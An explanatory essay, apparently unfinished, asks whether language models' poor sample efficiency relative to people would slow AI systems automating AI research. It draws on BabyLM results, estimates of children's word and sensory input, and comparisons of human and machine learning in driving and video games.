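# Does the human–machine gap in sample efficiency limit how fast AI can improve itself?

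## What sample efficiency means and how it could limit self-improvement

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Someone who can play a new card game properly after three hands is more sample-efficient at that game than someone who needs thirty. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have low sample efficiency. A leading model trains on at least tens of thousands of times more text than a person hears and reads by adulthood.

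The companies that build these models also use them for AI research. If AI systems come to do all of that research, each generation could design a better successor, and progress could become very fast. But systems that need so much data to learn might struggle to master what they had just invented. Some researchers expect a shortage of data to hold self-improvement back for years. Others expect it to slow self-improvement but not stop it from accelerating. Still others think that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, or that companies can close it by spending more on computing.

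### How companies build a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. Training finds good values for these parameters, and leading models have a very large number of them.

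Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer starts with random parameters and a huge body of text. The model predicts the next token, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The average error is called the loss. Developers also measure it on text kept out of training (the validation loss), because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. OpenAI recently published such figures for 13 of its models, using held-out material from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining is therefore improving quickly, but a falling loss does not by itself show how much text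 a model had to be trained on to reach that loss.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly. To make it good at tasks, developers add reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a coding task with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program checks each one, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more probable. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this as manufacturing data, since the developer uses computing power to find good answers and then trains the model on them. Patel notes that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. The method also fails if the model has no chance of finding a right answer, which is why companies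 pay human experts for large numbers of worked examples.

For messier work, companies use training environments, which are simulated tasks with built-in scoring. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, the purchase of a foreign company largely with borrowed money. A specialist in such deals assembles the confidential documents, spreadsheets and success criteria, and the model practises on the result. AI companies buy thousands of environments like this.

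Reinforcement learning accounts for much of what current models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but on a measure of general capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Sample efficiency therefore matters both in pretraining, where a model learns from text, and in reinforcement learning, where it learns by practising tasks.

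### Saving data and saving compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A learner can be efficient with data but inefficient with compute, or the reverse. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens the model processes.

Suppose two models reach the same validation loss. Model A has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 100 billion tokens in a single pass. Model B has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 10 billion tokens in four passes. Model B needed a tenth of the data, so it is ten times as sample-efficient. It also needed four times the compute, because it has ten times as many parameters and processed 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

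Most published figures on AI progress concern compute, so they don't show whether models have become better at learning from little data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Only the second figure reflects improvement in the learner, and it measures savings in operations, not tokens. The experiment was small by industry standards, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that better data explains most software progress, in which case the usual term, "algorithmic progress", is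 misleading.

### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement". In a 2008 post quoted by Lambert (2026) in *Lossy self-improvement*, Yudkowsky described an AI whose task is to redesign its own cognitive algorithms.

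AI companies are now trying to have each model do the research that produces the next one, including writing code, running experiments and preparing training data. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a chance of 60% or more that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, a view he calls reluctant. AI already does part of this work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report for Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two. Salvaggio recounts that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty", and that Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from publication.

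A software intelligence explosion is a narrower and better-defined version of Good's idea, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips barely grows. "Software" here covers everything apart from the chips, including training algorithms and data preparation. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. Diminishing returns slow this feedback because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past trends that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

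Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, dates the start of such an explosion from human–AI parity. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defines parity as the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Several things might hinder the explosion, including data bottlenecks, a shortage of compute for experiments, and techniques that help only in very large training runs. Davidson thinks this last obstacle is probably small (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

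### The argument for a data limit

Put as a chain of premises, the case that poor sample efficiency would limit self-improvement runs like this:

1. Language models need far more data than people do to reach the same level of skill.
2. This weakness persists until AI systems do most AI research, and for some time afterwards.
3. Each new generation of AI methods calls for training data that does not yet exist, because the methods are new.
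4. Therefore AI systems will be worse at using the methods they have just invented than at using the ones they inherited, and this will hold progress back.

Premise 1 looks secure if we only count words. Critics reply that this count leaves out what a person brings to the task, such as the results of evolution and years of seeing and touching things. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is sympathetic to that reply but maintains that the brain is still much more sample-efficient than existing neural networks.

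The argument depends on premise 2 more than it seems to. If somebody found a learning algorithm as sample-efficient as the human one before AI systems took over the research, premise 3 would hardly matter, because a good write-up would be enough to teach an AI system a new technique, as it often is for a person. The record so far gives premise 2 some support. Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much over the last few years, and Forethought, whose overall conclusion is far less pessimistic about data, also finds it unclear how much it has risen.

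As for premise 3, current AI research is very well documented. A model can learn about the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, from many tutorials, forum answers and working code that people wrote over several years. A technique that an AI system devised last week has no such literature. The system could write its own, but how well models learn from text written by other models is an empirical question.

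The argument also relies on an assumption missing from the list, that compute cannot substitute for data. Model B in the example above needed only a tenth of the text because its developer used four times the compute. If that trade works on a large scale, premise 1 can be true and the gap will add expense more than delay. But chips are scarce by definition in a software intelligence explosion, and any chip used to generate practice material or train again on old text is unavailable for experiments.

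### A later start, slower steps, or an end to acceleration

"Held back" in the conclusion could mean different things. As an invented example, suppose that after reaching parity with humans, AI systems would need 12 months to double the efficiency of AI software, 6 months to double it again and 3 months for a third doubling. A data limit could change this schedule in the following ways.

| Effect of the data limit | Extra wait before parity (months) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total |
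|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Later start | 18 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 39 |
| Slower steps | 0 | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| End to acceleration | 0 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 39 |

Three doublings take 39 months with either a later start or an end to acceleration, but the two limits are not equally serious. The fourth doubling takes only six weeks with a later start, compared with 15 months without acceleration. Slower steps fall between the two numerically, but they behave much more like the case with no data limit, because each doubling still takes half as long as the one before.

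Evidence for one of these effects is often weak evidence for another. A lack of recordings of how good researchers choose their experiments could delay parity by years without affecting progress afterward. The claim that acceleration would end is much stronger than premise 3, because it requires the burden of finding new data to grow with each generation, fast enough to cancel the gains from better software.

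### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley, a commentator on AI. A shortage of quantity means the developer has some data of a given kind, such as encyclopedia articles, but too little of it. A shortage of quality means the data teaches the right skill at too low a standard. A developer may have plenty of solutions to mathematics problems, for example, but still want careful, step-by-step expert solutions to hard ones. A shortage of coverage means the skill is missing from the data altogether. A company might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one.

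Better sample efficiency directly helps when there is too little data overall, because a learner that needs less data runs out later. It helps less when the data covers a topic poorly, and not at all when no relevant data exists. Premise 3 describes a gap in coverage, because existing text doesn't include methods that nobody had thought of when it was written.

### What Reed, Davidson and Patel conclude

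Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks automating AI research will not quickly produce systems that are superhuman in every field. Reed (2026) writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the data needed for most jobs will appear only as AI is used across the economy. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he applies the same doubt to AI research itself and suspects that the accumulated frictions would add several years to the process.

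Davidson concludes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research and would slow a software intelligence explosion once it began. He does not expect them to stop the explosion from accelerating, and he would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

Patel has changed his mind about how soon AI could automate AI research. In June 2026 he stressed how inefficiently models learn and left open whether automated researchers could solve the problem. By November he expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He still regards data as a large part of AI progress, but he points out that pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers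 work on and automated ones could therefore take over (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

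## Language models trained on as many words as a child hears

In his criticism of current models for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The arithmetic is correct, since 15 waking hours a day for 18 years at that rate gives 197 million words. He estimated that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, "close to a million fold" more.

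Developers of some open models, which anyone can download, have published the sizes of their training sets. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These sets are about 75,000 to 200,000 times larger than 200 million words. A ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest of them. A closed model may have been trained on that many, but the low end of Patel's range, 10 trillion, gives a ratio of only 50,000.

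### What children hear

Measured rates for children are lower than Patel's, which raises the ratio again. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) put the total for American children at under 100 million words by the start of adolescence. They rely on a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, who estimated that children between two months and four years old hear a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, a 12-year-old would have heard tens of millions of words, so 100 million is a generous round figure.

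Toddlers start producing sentences after only 10 to 30 million words, Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026. He said that if you train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the interview.

The ratio therefore depends as much on which person is chosen as on which model. The table below counts each word as one token, as Patel does. A stricter conversion would cut every ratio by a quarter.

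| Learner | Words so far | Ratio to a 15-trillion-token set | Ratio to a 40-trillion-token set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler starting to form sentences | 20 million | 750,000 | 2 million |
| 12-year-old, extrapolating from measured speech | 50 million | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| 13-year-old, rounding up | 100 million | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| Adult, at Patel's rate | 200 million | 75,000 | 200,000 |

So a million-fold gap does exist for a small enough child, though not for the adult in Patel's example. Popular accounts often give smaller numbers because they use older models. The website of BabyLM, a research competition, gives a ratio of "well over 10000", but that is for Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion words. According to *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Patel's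 2,000 words an hour, that is about a trillion words. Forty trillion tokens would take about 2.7 million years.

The amount of speech that adults address to children varies widely between cultures. *The BabyLM Challenge*, an article in The Transmitter by a researcher who competed in 2024, reports that these large differences go with only minor differences, or none, in how fast children acquire language. Part of the reason may be that children also learn from conversations they overhear. Either way, a child's word count doesn't seem to limit language learning tightly, which makes it hard to treat as a precise measure of how much data people need.

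A worse problem is that the ratios compare learners at different levels of skill, since a 12-year-old and a leading language model are far from equal at most things. Wilcox and colleagues note that Llama 3's training text covers dozens of languages and that 17% of it is computer code. Much of the 15 trillion tokens therefore covers things no child knows. A fairer test would train a model on as many words as a child hears and measure how skilled it becomes.

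### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM is a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Researchers from universities and a few companies have run it every year since 2023. Entrants to the main track may train a model on at most 100 million words, and those on a harder track get 10 million. The organisers supply a collection of text, but entrants can assemble their own within the same limits. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 collection, which has 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. The rest is mostly Simple English Wikipedia and recorded adult conversation.

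Most of the score comes from two sets of tests. BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE test comprehension, for instance whether one sentence follows from another. Before testing a model on these comprehension tasks, entrants train it further on labelled examples of each task.

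The first round drew 162 models. The table gives percentage scores from Wilcox and colleagues, who also ran the same tests on two models trained on far more text.

| Model | Pretraining text | Grammar (BLiMP) | Comprehension (GLUE and SuperGLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | about 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion tokens | 87 | 79 |
| BootBERT | 100 million words | 86 | 79 |
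| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85 | 78 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80 | 74 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75 | 70 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 10 million words | 63 | 62 |

ELC-BERT won both tracks. On grammar it matched a model trained on roughly 15,000 times as much text, and the best entry scored within a few percentage points of people. Its score also dropped surprisingly little when it was trained on only 10 million words. Linguists have long argued over whether children could learn certain constructions from the speech they hear without some inborn knowledge of grammar. Wilcox and colleagues looked separately at the test items relevant to that dispute, and the small models did about as well on them as on the others.

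Researchers who tried to close the gap in English grammar have closed most of it. The winners did have one advantage over children, because the 2023 rules allowed unlimited passes through the same text. The winning entry made hundreds of passes, although most of the benefit came in the first 20.

Architecture and training objective have made the most difference in every round. One 2023 winner came from a family of models that learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT, which won both text tracks in 2024, combines this with next-word prediction. Another 2023 winner made extra examples by recombining sentences from its training text, which The Transmitter likens to an internal monologue. A similar attempt the next year did less well.

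In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to about ten passes over the training data, partly because hundreds of repetitions don't resemble what a child hears and partly because better-funded groups could afford more of them. They did not limit compute directly. In their 2026 call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues point out that by some estimates the entries probably use no more computation than a child's brain does.

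Under the new limit, no competition entry at 100 million words beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which Charpentier and colleagues had retrained as a baseline. The best version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0 on the language tests, while the top entry, a diffusion model that learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden, scored 58.4. At 10 million words, a model that concentrates on hiding the words it finds hardest to predict scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline. A design that divides the work among specialised sub-networks scored highest on a separate measure of resemblance to people, which uses data such as reading times and the endings people give to made-up words.

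GPT-BERT is still the reference model for both tracks in 2026. That fits the claim that sample efficiency improves slowly, but only four teams entered the 100-million-word track in 2025, so it is weak evidence of a ceiling. A new track in 2026 mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. One entrant, exusiaiw, reports an average score of about 45 to 47 for its model on this track, compared with 38.9 for the best baseline.

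### Lesson plans, pictures and teachers

Because children learn so well from so little, BabyLM's entrants have repeatedly tried to copy how children are taught, but mostly it hasn't worked.

A curriculum, which gives the model short, simple sentences first and harder ones later, was again the most common method in 2025, but it has rarely produced a better model. The Transmitter describes one exception from 2024. Suchir Salhan, a graduate student at Cambridge, and colleagues left the order of the sentences alone and changed which words they hid from the model, starting with nouns and verbs and moving on to determiners, conjunctions and adjectives. This seems closer to how a toddler catches a few familiar words in an adult conversation than to a reading scheme, and it improved the model in several languages.

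Models trained on pictures as well as text have done worse. No entry in the 2024 image track beat the organisers' baselines. The only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the visual tests, compared with 49.7 for the better baseline, and it also scored lower on the text tests. The competition may be partly at fault, because the organisers supplied the images already converted to numbers by another model. Ganescu and colleagues, who won an outstanding-paper award in 2025, argued that this format limits what a model can learn. They nevertheless beat the baselines by letting their model decide word by word how much to rely on the picture.

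Feedback from a teacher model worked a little better. In the winning 2025 entry, a small model completed stories and a much larger Llama model graded each attempt for coherence, readability and creativity. Reinforcement learning then made the small model more likely to produce completions like those that had earned high grades. It scored slightly above the baseline for that track, 54.4 to 54.1, but well below GPT-BERT, which was trained only on text. Gul and colleagues have since merged the image and teacher tracks into the text ones, citing too few entries and poor results.

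These failures suggest that a developer can't close the gap just by adding pictures and conversation to a standard training recipe. We can infer little from them about whether pictures and conversation help children.

### Where 100 million words fall short

The small models do best on grammar. On a test of everyday knowledge, in which the model must choose a plausible continuation over an implausible one, the 2025 entries scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. In another award-winning paper from that year, Askari and colleagues tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

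The comprehension scores also don't show how many more examples of each task the models received than people did. The people who set the human standard on GLUE received instructions and 20 examples per task. The models trained on far more, with up to 10,000 examples per task even after the organisers trimmed the larger tasks in 2025 to save computing time. The small models still scored below people.

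The organisers looked into avoiding the extra training by describing each task in a prompt, as most people do with a chatbot, but found that models of this size could not reliably learn from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, who found that the internal circuits needed for this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, roughly 20 to 40 times the BabyLM limit.

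This matters more for self-improvement than the grammar scores do, because an automated researcher would have to pick up newly invented methods in the same way. Large models can do this to some extent, so they are much more sample-efficient when reading a prompt than they were in pretraining. But they have to train on a great deal of text first, while a person can do it after hearing 100 million words. That may be tolerable, since a developer only has to train each model once and every copy benefits.

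### Models trained on individual children's recordings

The BabyLM collection includes film subtitles and encyclopedia articles, so it is not much like any child's experience. Some researchers have therefore fitted children with head-mounted cameras and trained models on the recordings.

The best-known early study came from Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University in 2024. They trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech recorded from one child between the ages of six months and two years, about 1% of the child's waking time. The model learned to associate video frames with the words spoken at that moment. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had learned what many everyday nouns refer to, which is part of learning language, but it could not build a sentence or hold a conversation.

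In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) asked how much a model can learn from only the words a child hears. They used transcripts from BabyView, about 1,500 hours of video from cameras worn by children aged six months to three years, and kept those from 20 families who spoke only English. These transcripts totaled 2.8 million tokens, ranging from about 1,000 to about 725,000 per family. They trained one model on each family's transcripts, one on all the transcripts combined, and four on mixtures from 2, 5, 10 or 20 families, each cut to the length of the largest single family's transcripts. They did this with two sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-BERT, five times each.

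Grammar improved with more data, but almost nothing else did. The larger GPT-2 picked the grammatical sentence 55% of the time on average when trained on data from a single family, 58% with data from the largest family and 67% with data from all 20. The correlation between its judgements of which words are similar in meaning and people's judgements rose only from 0.05 to 0.15. On general knowledge it scored 50% throughout, the same as guessing, even though the researchers had dropped every question containing a word that never occurs in the recordings.

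Feng and colleagues then trained the same models on 10 to 200 million tokens of simple conversations between children and adults, written by GPT-4. This time the scores rose on all four tests, by about the same amount each time the data doubled. One explanation they offer is that the invented conversations cover more topics than talk at home. Families tend to repeat the same few topics, and few parents explain out loud that dropped cups fall. If that explanation is right, more hours of the same talk would not add the missing topics. But GPT-4 was trained on a large part of the internet, so its conversations indirectly draw on far more language than a child hears.

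In the same study, models trained on similar amounts of speech from different homes differed by several points, and mixing in more families without increasing the total amount of speech did not reliably help. Feng and colleagues looked for the cause among 175 features of the transcripts. The features that best predicted a good model included how strongly neighbouring words depend on each other, how varied the sequences of nouns, verbs and other word types are, and how much the child speaks. These are plausible, and they fit research suggesting that children benefit more from rich input than from a large amount of it. But with 175 candidate features and only 25 training sets, some of these results could easily be due to chance, and some of the predictive features partly measure the size of the training set. Retraining the same model on the same data also changed its grammar score by two or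 three points.

Finally, the researchers compared the models with the children themselves. They estimated the age at which children learn each word from parents' questionnaires about which words their child could say. Words the models predicted well tended to be ones children learn early, but counting how often each word occurs predicted those ages at least as well.

The study shows that the words in these transcripts carry little of what a three-year-old knows about the world, so the child must get the rest from somewhere else. It doesn't establish that GPT-2 is a hopeless learner, because the 2.8 million tokens from all 20 families together are less than a third of the lower figure Frank gives for a toddler's first sentences. Nobody has yet recorded everything a single child hears, so nobody has been able to train a model on exactly the same words.

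### Counting what a child sees

Sensory data is the obvious candidate to explain the gap, and the best-known attempt to count it comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second each and by the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, which gives about 1.15 million gigabytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, is about 20,000 gigabytes. By this count, the four-year-old has taken in nearly 60 times as much data as the language model and is no longer the more efficient learner.

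*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reworks the estimate for a 12-year-old, with three corrections. First, Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres. That is about 10 bits a second per fibre, compared with the 80 LeCun assumed. Second, the two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% to the total instead of doubling it. Third, training sets have grown to 40 trillion tokens.

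With these changes, a child receives about 12 million bits a second. Over 200 million waking seconds, that makes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300,000 gigabytes, about 4 times the 80,000 gigabytes that the text takes up as stored. But English is highly predictable. At about one bit of real information per letter, the text shrinks to a quarter of its stored size, and the child receives about 15 times as much. By the essay's guess, hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body might double that ratio.

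The correction removes most of LeCun's margin but still leaves the child with more data than the model, because it compresses the text much more than the vision. The retina strips out some repetition before the signal reaches the brain, but a child who stares at the same bedroom wall every morning still receives bits, few of them informative. The essay acknowledges that it has not allowed for this. Patel puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, while the essay's own figure, at its four bits per token, converts to 600 trillion tokens. These estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so comparing the child's data with the model's can't settle much.

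Patel makes an argument about blind and deaf people that avoids the counting problem. He says they miss out on an enormous amount of sensory data but are just as intelligent as everyone else, so that data can't be what makes people smart. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This second claim is weaker because he gives no count, and a signed conversation contains as much language as a spoken one.

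Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher whose views the essay disputes, replies similarly in its comments. He recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where a missing sense is directly needed. Byrnes thinks the chart should include blind and deafblind people alongside everyone else, and should count the images that leading models train on as part of the models' data.

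The comparison depends heavily on how much information the senses other than vision carry. If vision is 99% of the total, a blind 12-year-old has received only about 15% as much information as the text corpus contains, and the child is again the more efficient learner. If the essay is right that the other senses carry as much as vision does, the blind child has received about 15 times as much information as the corpus contains. Nobody in the exchange offers measurements of touch or body sense that would show which estimate is right.

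Even so, the reply seriously weakens LeCun's argument, because LeCun counted only input from the optic nerve, and blind people learn without it. It is less effective against the broader idea that children already know a lot when they start learning words. A blind child handles objects, moves around, wants things and gets answers from other people, and can form concepts from all of this before learning the words for them. The essay's example is a child who sees a striped, horse-like animal and hears "zebra". The child can learn the word at once because it already distinguishes animals from other things and only the label is new.

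## People and machines learning to play video games and drive

Patel estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026. Its software has also driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising the company's self-driving software.

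Patel says the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience. At 15 waking hours a day, those years come to about 88,000 hours, which allows a rough check of his estimate.

| Driving experience | Hours at 30 mph | Multiple of 20 hours of lessons | Multiple of 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 300 million road miles | 10 million | 500,000 | 110 |
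| Tesla, 10 billion supervised miles | 330 million | 17 million | 3,800 |
| Waymo, simulation, taking 20 billion miles | 670 million | 33 million | 7,600 |

Patel's range fits the totals for Tesla and the simulations, but not Waymo's road miles. None of these totals measures how many miles the software needed to learn to drive. Waymo's cars drove their 300 million miles without a human driver, so the software could already drive when they started.

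People and machines also end up driving to different standards. Waymo says its cars crash far less often than people do, which few would expect of a new 16-year-old driver. But Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to step in. A new driver may have seen few construction zones, but knows what the cones, barriers and workers are there for.

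### What the teenager already knows

By 16, a person can judge distances, predict how a rolling ball will move, guess what a pedestrian is about to do and read a road sign. Driving lessons add the controls, the traffic rules and practice in combining them. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes these lessons as the short final stage of a training run that has already lasted almost two decades. Waymo's software also has a head start, because the company gives it detailed maps, which it calls a "prior". A prior is what a learner already assumes before it meets a new task.

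Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's data is unfair, and proposes a fairer comparison. A general-purpose learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, then get 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says no known algorithm would then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He concludes that the brain can do things no existing algorithm can, even with the same data.

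The essay's author answers that the network driving the car has to fit on the car's own computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most. The author estimates a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program would learn to drive as well as a person, given over 1,000 times that memory and about two years of varied driving. Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 900 times as long as the teenager's lessons but only a fifth of the time the teenager has been awake.

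They disagree less than they seem to at first. Both think some ideas are missing, and the author says one of these is how to train a good world model, so that what it learns carries over to new situations. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action. Having one is evidently not enough, since Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside world models.

Byrnes and the author disagree mostly about how much compute human-level sample efficiency would take. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AI from scratch, while the author expects this to take at least 1,000 times as much compute. The lack of such an AI so far doesn't settle the dispute, because companies would also pass over a method that worked but was too expensive. The answer matters a lot for self-improvement. If Byrnes is right, automated researchers might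 find an algorithm that removes the data handicap and also frees up chips. If the author is right, improving sample efficiency will take chips that they would rather use for experiments.

### A video game without the usual cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a platform game in which the player avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. Then they made versions with the same underlying structure but hid or changed particular cues, to stop players from using some of what they already knew. For each version they recruited 120 new players online and told them nothing about the goal.

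| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hide where one can walk and climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (the monster and spikes look like coins and ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the background textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
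| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, so players had been using the pictures to work out the goal. But the most general assumptions helped most. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what the objects were. Making gravity pull sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time players took to only about three minutes.

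Players wandered almost at random when all the visual cues were masked, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

This game was too hard for the machine learners of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people and machines on a smaller one. A reinforcement-learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million actions to solve it, whether the pictures were meaningful or scrambled. People needed 3,000 actions with meaningful pictures and 6,500 with scrambled ones, so scrambling cut their advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If people slowed down elevenfold on the smaller game, as they did on the larger one, they would need 33,000 actions, still about 120 times fewer than the program.

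That is a large remainder, but some of it may also come from prior knowledge rather than a better way of learning. Even in the hardest version, people knew that things fall, that the left key moves the figure left and that games have goals. The experiment shows that prior knowledge explains a good part of human speed, but it can't show that this knowledge explains all of it.

The machine also had a prior. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which processes matching patterns the same way wherever they appear. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points to a 2021 experiment in which Tsividis and colleagues built in much more prior knowledge. They gave a program hand-written concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style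 games almost as quickly as people do. The program was not a deep neural network, so its success isn't evidence that such a network could acquire these concepts easily. It does suggest that a learner with the right concepts doesn't need an unusual learning rule.

Priors can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made another small game with a visible princess and some hidden rewards. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while a program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

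### Two hours of Atari

Sample efficiency also depends on how a program learns, as a standard test called Atari 100k shows. The program starts each of 26 old video games knowing nothing about it and gets 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, per game.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns a world model as it plays. One network condenses the screen into an internal state. Another predicts the next state and reward for each action. A third identifies promising actions, and a fourth estimates how much more reward the program can expect from a given state. Before each move, the program picks several candidate actions, simulates each one in the world model, drops the weaker ones and looks further ahead from the rest.

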